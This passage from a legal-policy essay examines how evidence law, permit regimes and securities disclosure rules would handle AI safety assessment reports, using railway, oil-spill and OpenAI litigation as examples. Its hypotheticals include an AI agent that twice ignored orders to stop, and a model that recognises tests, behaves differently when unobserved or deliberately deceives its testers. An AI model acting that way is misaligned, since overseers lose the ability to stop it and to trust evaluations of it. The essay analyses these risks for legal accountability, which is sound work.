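The developer might answer that the report falls under the business records exception, which covers records that someone with knowledge of an event made at about the time it happened, as a regular practice of the organisation. The exception exists because a company depends on its own payroll or server logs and so has good reason to keep them accurate. The other side can still keep a record out by showing that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy.

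The leading case on the limits of this exception is *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), which arose from an accident at a Massachusetts railway crossing in 1940. Two days after the accident, the train's driver gave a signed statement to a railway official and a representative of the state's utilities commission. He died before the trial, and the railway offered his statement as a business record because it regularly took such statements. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge had rightly excluded it. Justice William Douglas wrote that the "primary utility" of such reports was "in litigating, not in railroading". If regular preparation were enough, any company could make its own version of an accident admissible by setting up a system to record it.

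The appeals court's earlier opinion in the same case, the Second Circuit's *Hoffman v. Palmer* (1942), discussed two older rulings about railway conductors. One court admitted a conductor's routine trip report in a dispute over whether a woman had been a passenger. Another excluded a conductor's account of an accident because he had written it to help the company in a possible lawsuit.

The agent's automatic logs are like the trip report, and an assessment commissioned after the hospital incident would be like the accident report. The pre-release assessment is harder to classify. If the developer used it to decide whether to release the agent, it was part of the business of making AI. If the developer mainly wanted it to show a future jury, *Palmer* is a serious obstacle to admitting it. A yearly audit under a law such as Illinois's would be regular, but regularity did not make the railway's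 accident report admissible.

Even if the exception covers the report, it may not cover the developer's assurances inside it. Those assurances are hearsay within hearsay, and each layer needs its own exception. The developer will therefore usually have to call the assessor as a witness, and she must satisfy Rule 702's requirements for experts. She may base her opinion on inadmissible information if experts in her field would reasonably rely on such information. AI assessors routinely rely on developers' assurances, but often because they can't get anything better, so the practice is weak evidence that the reliance is reasonable.

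The developer normally can't use her testimony to put the assurances themselves before the jury. To prove its account of the training, it would have to call someone who took part. This is a good result, because the patient's lawyer could then question someone who knows the facts.

Suppose the assessor testifies that she saw no sign of the agent recognising her tests, but she once emailed a colleague that it probably had. Under the old rule, jurors who saw an unsworn email like this could normally use it only to decide whether to believe her. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) has changed the rule so that, from 1 December 2026, they can also treat the email as evidence that the agent did recognise the tests.

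The developer could also try to have the report admitted by offering it to show what its managers had read before the release, rather than to prove that the agent was safe. The report is not hearsay when offered for that purpose, and what the managers knew matters in a negligence case. But jurors may find it hard to read the words "low risk" without treating them as proof of safety.

### The patient offers the developer's own report

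Suppose the developer also admitted in its own published safety report that the agent had twice ignored an order to stop during testing. The patient can offer the report to prove that the agent ignored the orders, without finding a hearsay exception or calling the report's author, because a party's own statement is not hearsay when an opponent offers it against that party. The developer has little basis for objecting that it could not cross-examine the source, since the statement is its own and it can call its staff to explain it.

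The same document can therefore be easier for one side to use as evidence than for the other. In an example from an Indiana University teaching text, a tenant can use a landlord's record of damage to a home against the landlord directly, but the landlord can use it only after showing that it qualifies as a business record. A party's statement can be used against that party even if the speaker did not personally know the facts, according to New York State Courts' *Admission by Party*, which cites a decision from 1899.

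This rule suits AI developers' reports well, because a developer's admissions of weakness, like a lenient assessor's refusals, count for more than its reassurances. But an admission deserves this extra weight only if the developer was in a position to know whether it was true. For example, a developer's engineers know whether the agent ignored an order, but they are guessing, like everyone else, when they write that it may be hiding its reasoning.

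The outside assessor's report is harder for the patient to use, but a case over the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill offers a helpful precedent. BP had hired John Wright, of the contractor Boots & Coots, to report on a pressure test done on the rig shortly before the blowout. When people suing BP wanted to use his report, BP objected that Wright was an independent contractor who did not speak for the company, and that the report was an early draft based on incomplete information. In his *Order and Reasons* (2011), Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana admitted the report against BP because BP had asked Wright to write about that subject. He would consider the report's weaknesses when deciding how much weight to give it.

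Other courts have been less willing to treat a hired expert's words as the client's. In *Pernix Ireland Pain DAC et al v. Alvogen Malta Operations Ltd* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware relied on an appeals court's view that experts are supposed to be impartial even when one side pays them, so they are not normally that side's agents. LexPlug's *Sabel v. Mead Johnson & Co* describes a 1990 case about an antidepressant in which a judge excluded statements by the manufacturer's outside consultants because the company did not control the consultants. However, Porter Wright's *Trial Tactics* (2017) describes a 1980 case in which an appeals court attributed a bus-accident analyst's statements to the party that had hired him.

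These cases create an awkward incentive, because the more independent an assessor is, the less likely a court is to treat her report as the developer's own statement. A court would admit an employee's warning against the developer, but might not admit the same warning from an independent assessor. The patient could still call the assessor as a witness, offer her warning to show that the developer knew of the danger, or argue that the developer adopted the report by endorsing it. A developer that quotes her favourable verdict in an advertisement has probably adopted the verdict, but not necessarily her criticisms. Legislators could solve the problem by making any compulsory audit report admissible against the company that commissioned it.

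### A regulator relies on the report to permit release

Illinois, California and New York do not make developers get a regulator's permission before they release a model. If a future law required permission, the hearsay rule would matter much less, because officials deciding on a permit can generally read reports whose authors never testify. The officials would have to ask the questions themselves that a patient's lawyer would ask in court.

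The developer should have the burden of proof, as applicants for nuclear reactor permits did, because it holds the training records and decides when to apply. The regulator could refuse to accept the developer's account of training until its own staff had checked it. Its staff could not check how the agent behaves when unobserved, so the regulator would have to either refuse the permit or make an assumption about that behaviour.

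If an AI regulator relied on an unverifiable assumption but disclosed it and gave plausible reasons for it, a court would probably uphold the decision, as in *Baltimore Gas*. But before a court defers, the regulator should work out what would happen if the assumption were wrong, as the nuclear regulator's staff did for leaking waste. An AI agent that can shut down hospitals might do a great deal of harm if the assumption about it is wrong.

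A permit also needs an expiry condition, because developers change AI systems constantly. If the developer updates the agent every month and each update has a 2 per cent chance of making the assessment invalid, there is a 22 per cent chance that at least one update will have done so after a year. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and the conditions under which they are valid, and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A permit could likewise end if the developer retrains the agent or if someone finds that it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

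### The developer cites the report to investors

Suppose the developer is raising money and tells investors that an independent assessor found its agent low-risk. If it leaves out her two conditions, investors may think she checked both. Under the US Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, an opinion in a company's share-offering documents can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about the opinion's basis.

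English law leads to a similar result. Hogan Lovells' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a law firm's commentary on litigation risks, says that UK courts often treat an assurance as implying that the supplier did a proper analysis and had reasonable grounds. It predicts disputes over whether companies reported benchmark results selectively or relied on unstated assumptions. General warnings may carry little weight if they conflict with a specific promise. A small-print warning that AI is unpredictable would therefore be a poor substitute for stating the assessor's conditions next to her conclusion.

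These rules apply easily to AI because a court can enforce them without deciding whether the agent is safe. It only has to compare what the developer told investors with what the developer knew about the assessment. But a reliance defence makes little sense for the account of the agent's training, because the developer gave the assessor that account. The developer could reasonably rely on her interpretation of the test results, unless it had pressed for that interpretation, as Loews did in *Boardwalk*.

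Disclosure protects investors better than it protects patients. An investor who reads the report's conditions can refuse to invest or offer a lower price. A patient has probably never heard of the report and did not choose the hospital's software.

| Use of the report | Rule that works unchanged | Rule that needs adapting | Rule that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's defence | The author normally has to testify | Experts may reasonably rely on what others tell them | Judging a method by its known error rate |
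| The patient's case | A party's own statements are usable against it | Only an authorised outsider's words count as the party's own | Giving an admission extra weight, if the developer is only guessing |
| A regulator's permit | The applicant has the burden of proof | Courts defer to the regulator's predictions | Letting an approval stand until the next yearly review |
| A statement to investors | A stated opinion implies reasonable grounds | The company discloses whether anyone verified its information | The reliance defence, for facts the developer supplied |

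### Has any court ruled on an AI safety assessment?

No court appears to have decided whether an AI safety assessment is admissible or how much weight it deserves. The closest ruling comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit claiming that OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. OpenAI wanted to refer to an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale into the board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman.

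In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let OpenAI's witnesses say that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that "a prominent law firm conducted an independent investigation" on which OpenAI had relied. Describing the investigation's scope or nature would have required a "mini-trial" about it. She also excluded press releases and other documents about the decision by the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Nobody from either office was due to testify, so Musk's lawyers would have had no one to cross-examine.

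If other judges follow her, an AI developer that doesn't call the assessor as a witness will find it hard to tell a jury that it relied on an independent assessment. But the ruling concerned the dismissal of an executive, a side issue in Musk's case. The quality of the safety work would be central to the patient's lawsuit, so a judge would have less reason to avoid a detailed dispute about it.

The rest of the case settled nothing about safety. The judge warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, as ABC News reported, and the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In another case, in August 2026, a judge held that the American government had illegally designated Anthropic a national security risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules War Department's designation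 of Anthropic as a national security risk was illegal*. That case was about how the government had treated a company, not an assessment of its models.

The committees that write the federal evidence rules have also proposed, but not adopted, a Rule 707 for cases in which a party offers an AI system's output as something like an expert opinion. The rule could matter for safety assessments because assessors use AI to search transcripts for misbehaviour. According to Proskauer, a law firm, the committee in charge sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule is more than three years away at the earliest. In the meantime, judges can apply Rule 702 to an assessor who presents such results herself.

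### Can the patient's expert check the report?

Legal rules on expert evidence depend heavily on an opponent who can expose mistakes. The patient's expert can test the agent now on sale, but the developer may have changed it since the accident, and she can't see how it was trained unless the developer shows her. This is a strong reason to doubt that cross-examination will work as well for AI as for dams.

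A court can reduce the gap by ordering the developer to hand over records and provide the old version under a duty of confidentiality. Outside experts can also learn much by testing a model. In a copyright dispute in California, the authors' expert used one language model in testing another and concluded that the tested model memorises writers' styles and works. The authors are opposing an attempt to exclude that opinion, according to *Authors* (2026), in Mealey's.

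Under the federal rules, the judge could also appoint an expert of their own choosing and decide how the parties share the cost, and both sides could cross-examine the expert. This prevents the developer from picking a sympathetic assessor, but it may be difficult to find someone suitable. Johnson argues that the leading experts on an advanced experiment tend to be the people working on it, and that a close-knit group may control how everyone else understands the risk. AI developers compete with one another, so a court has more choice than it would in a dispute over the world's largest particle collider. But an employee of a rival developer, while knowing the subject well, would have an interest in the outcome.

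### When equal access does not help

Even full access to the developer's files would leave the agent's unobserved behaviour untested. Johnson describes a similar problem in physics, where assessing an experiment may require the knowledge that the experiment is supposed to produce.

A calculation shows how much this can limit the value of access. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the account of training is true and, independently, a 70 per cent chance that the agent behaved normally under test. The regulator puts the chance that the agent is low-risk at 95 per cent if both are true and 50 per cent otherwise.

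The probability that both premises hold is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. The overall chance that the agent is low-risk is therefore 0.63 × 0.95 + 0.37 × 0.5, or about 78 per cent. If the regulator's staff inspect the records and confirm the account of training, that chance rises only to about 82 per cent. Certainty about the agent's behaviour under test would raise it to about 91 per cent, but nobody can provide that certainty. These numbers are invented, and inspection would help more if the regulator had stronger doubts about the developer's honesty.

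Someone who only has to decide what is more likely than not could accept 78 per cent, but a regulator deciding whether thousands of hospitals may use the agent should probably want more. So the same report can be good enough for one legal purpose but not another, even if everyone agrees about the evidence.

### Can anyone score the assessors?

Judges may ask for an expert's error rate. Researchers could measure that rate for the Gujarat auditors, but catastrophes are so rare that there are almost no cases from which to calculate one for assessments of catastrophic risk.

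Suppose an assessor clears 50 agents, and ten of them each have a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. There is about a 90 per cent chance that none of them will cause one within ten years. An assessor who had correctly rejected those ten would also have a clean record, so a decade without a catastrophe barely distinguishes a careful assessor from a careless one. A judge should therefore give little weight to an assessor's clean record.

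Courts can still look at an assessor's record on smaller questions. Johnson recounts that a magnet for CERN's Large Hadron Collider exploded during a test in 2007 because its designers had made a simple mistake about the balance of forces, which four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed. People could learn that these reviews were unreliable without waiting to see whether the collider produced a black hole. An AI assessor also makes predictions that others can check fairly soon, such as how often a model will break its instructions in ordinary use. If she is often wrong about these, a court has good reason to doubt her on catastrophes. A good record is weaker evidence in her favor, because a model that deliberately deceives its testers might fool someone who is good at predicting ordinary errors.

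### Would strict rules leave any evidence?

If a judge excluded every AI assessment with an unverified premise, very few would be left. In a single evaluation, for example, METR took nine assurances from OpenAI as true. Like the residents below the dam, the patient has the burden of proof and could then lose for lack of evidence.

The hearsay rule is less drastic than this, because it keeps out the report but lets its author testify. Judges can also admit hearsay outside the usual exceptions if it has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness and the party can't reasonably obtain better evidence on the point. A developer that could have called the assessor to testify would struggle to meet the second condition. When a judge sits without a jury, as in the BP case, it is often more sensible to admit a flawed report and give it less weight.

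The objection is stronger against a strict regulator, which might never permit an advanced AI system if it rejected every untestable premise. But it could allow a limited release, for example by letting the agent diagnose faults in a hospital's network without the power to shut anything down. The developer could then sell something useful, and a mistaken premise would do less damage.

### Would strict rules punish honest assessors?

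An assessor who lists nine assumptions gives an opposing lawyer nine things to attack, while one who writes only that the agent is low-risk may look more confident. The federal rules let an expert state her opinion without first giving the facts behind it, so the other side has to ask for them. If judges favor the less candid assessor, others will learn to leave out their assumptions.

Judges can avoid this by treating an assessor's hidden assumptions more harshly than her disclosed ones, as the *EcoFactor* majority seemed inclined to do. The developer would still have to prove its account of training.

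Assessors also need to know that they won't be liable for a developer's lies. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who work in good faith, as long as they follow established good practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability. Such a rule should protect an assessor who openly relied on a false assurance, but not the developer that gave it.

### What about the critics' forecasts?

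Developers can fairly object that predictions of disaster from AI also depend on premises nobody can test. OpenAI made this argument against Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and Musk's expert on AI safety. According to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer claimed that Russell had put the risk to humanity at 1 to 3 per cent a year over ten years, with no scientific basis. Those figures would give a total risk of about 10 to 26 per cent over the decade.

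Gonzalez Rogers let Russell testify that AI is powerful, that it poses substantial risks unless people learn to understand and control it better, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue it anyway. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic. Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not endorse the probabilities he cited, and she held that an expert can't simply pass on other people's statements. She also thought the unsupported figures could unfairly prejudice the jury.

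Her reasoning applies equally to a safety assessor who passes on a developer's assurances. It does not rule out every forecast of catastrophe. An expert who made his own estimate and explained each step would have a better chance of being allowed to testify, although nobody could test the final number.

A judge can treat both sides alike while expecting different evidence from them. The developer can prove how it trained the agent, while a critic usually can't, so a judge should be stricter with the developer when it offers only an assurance about training. Neither can prove how the agent behaves when nobody is watching, so on that question a confident "low risk" from the developer's assessor needs as much justification as a critic's estimate of 3 per cent.
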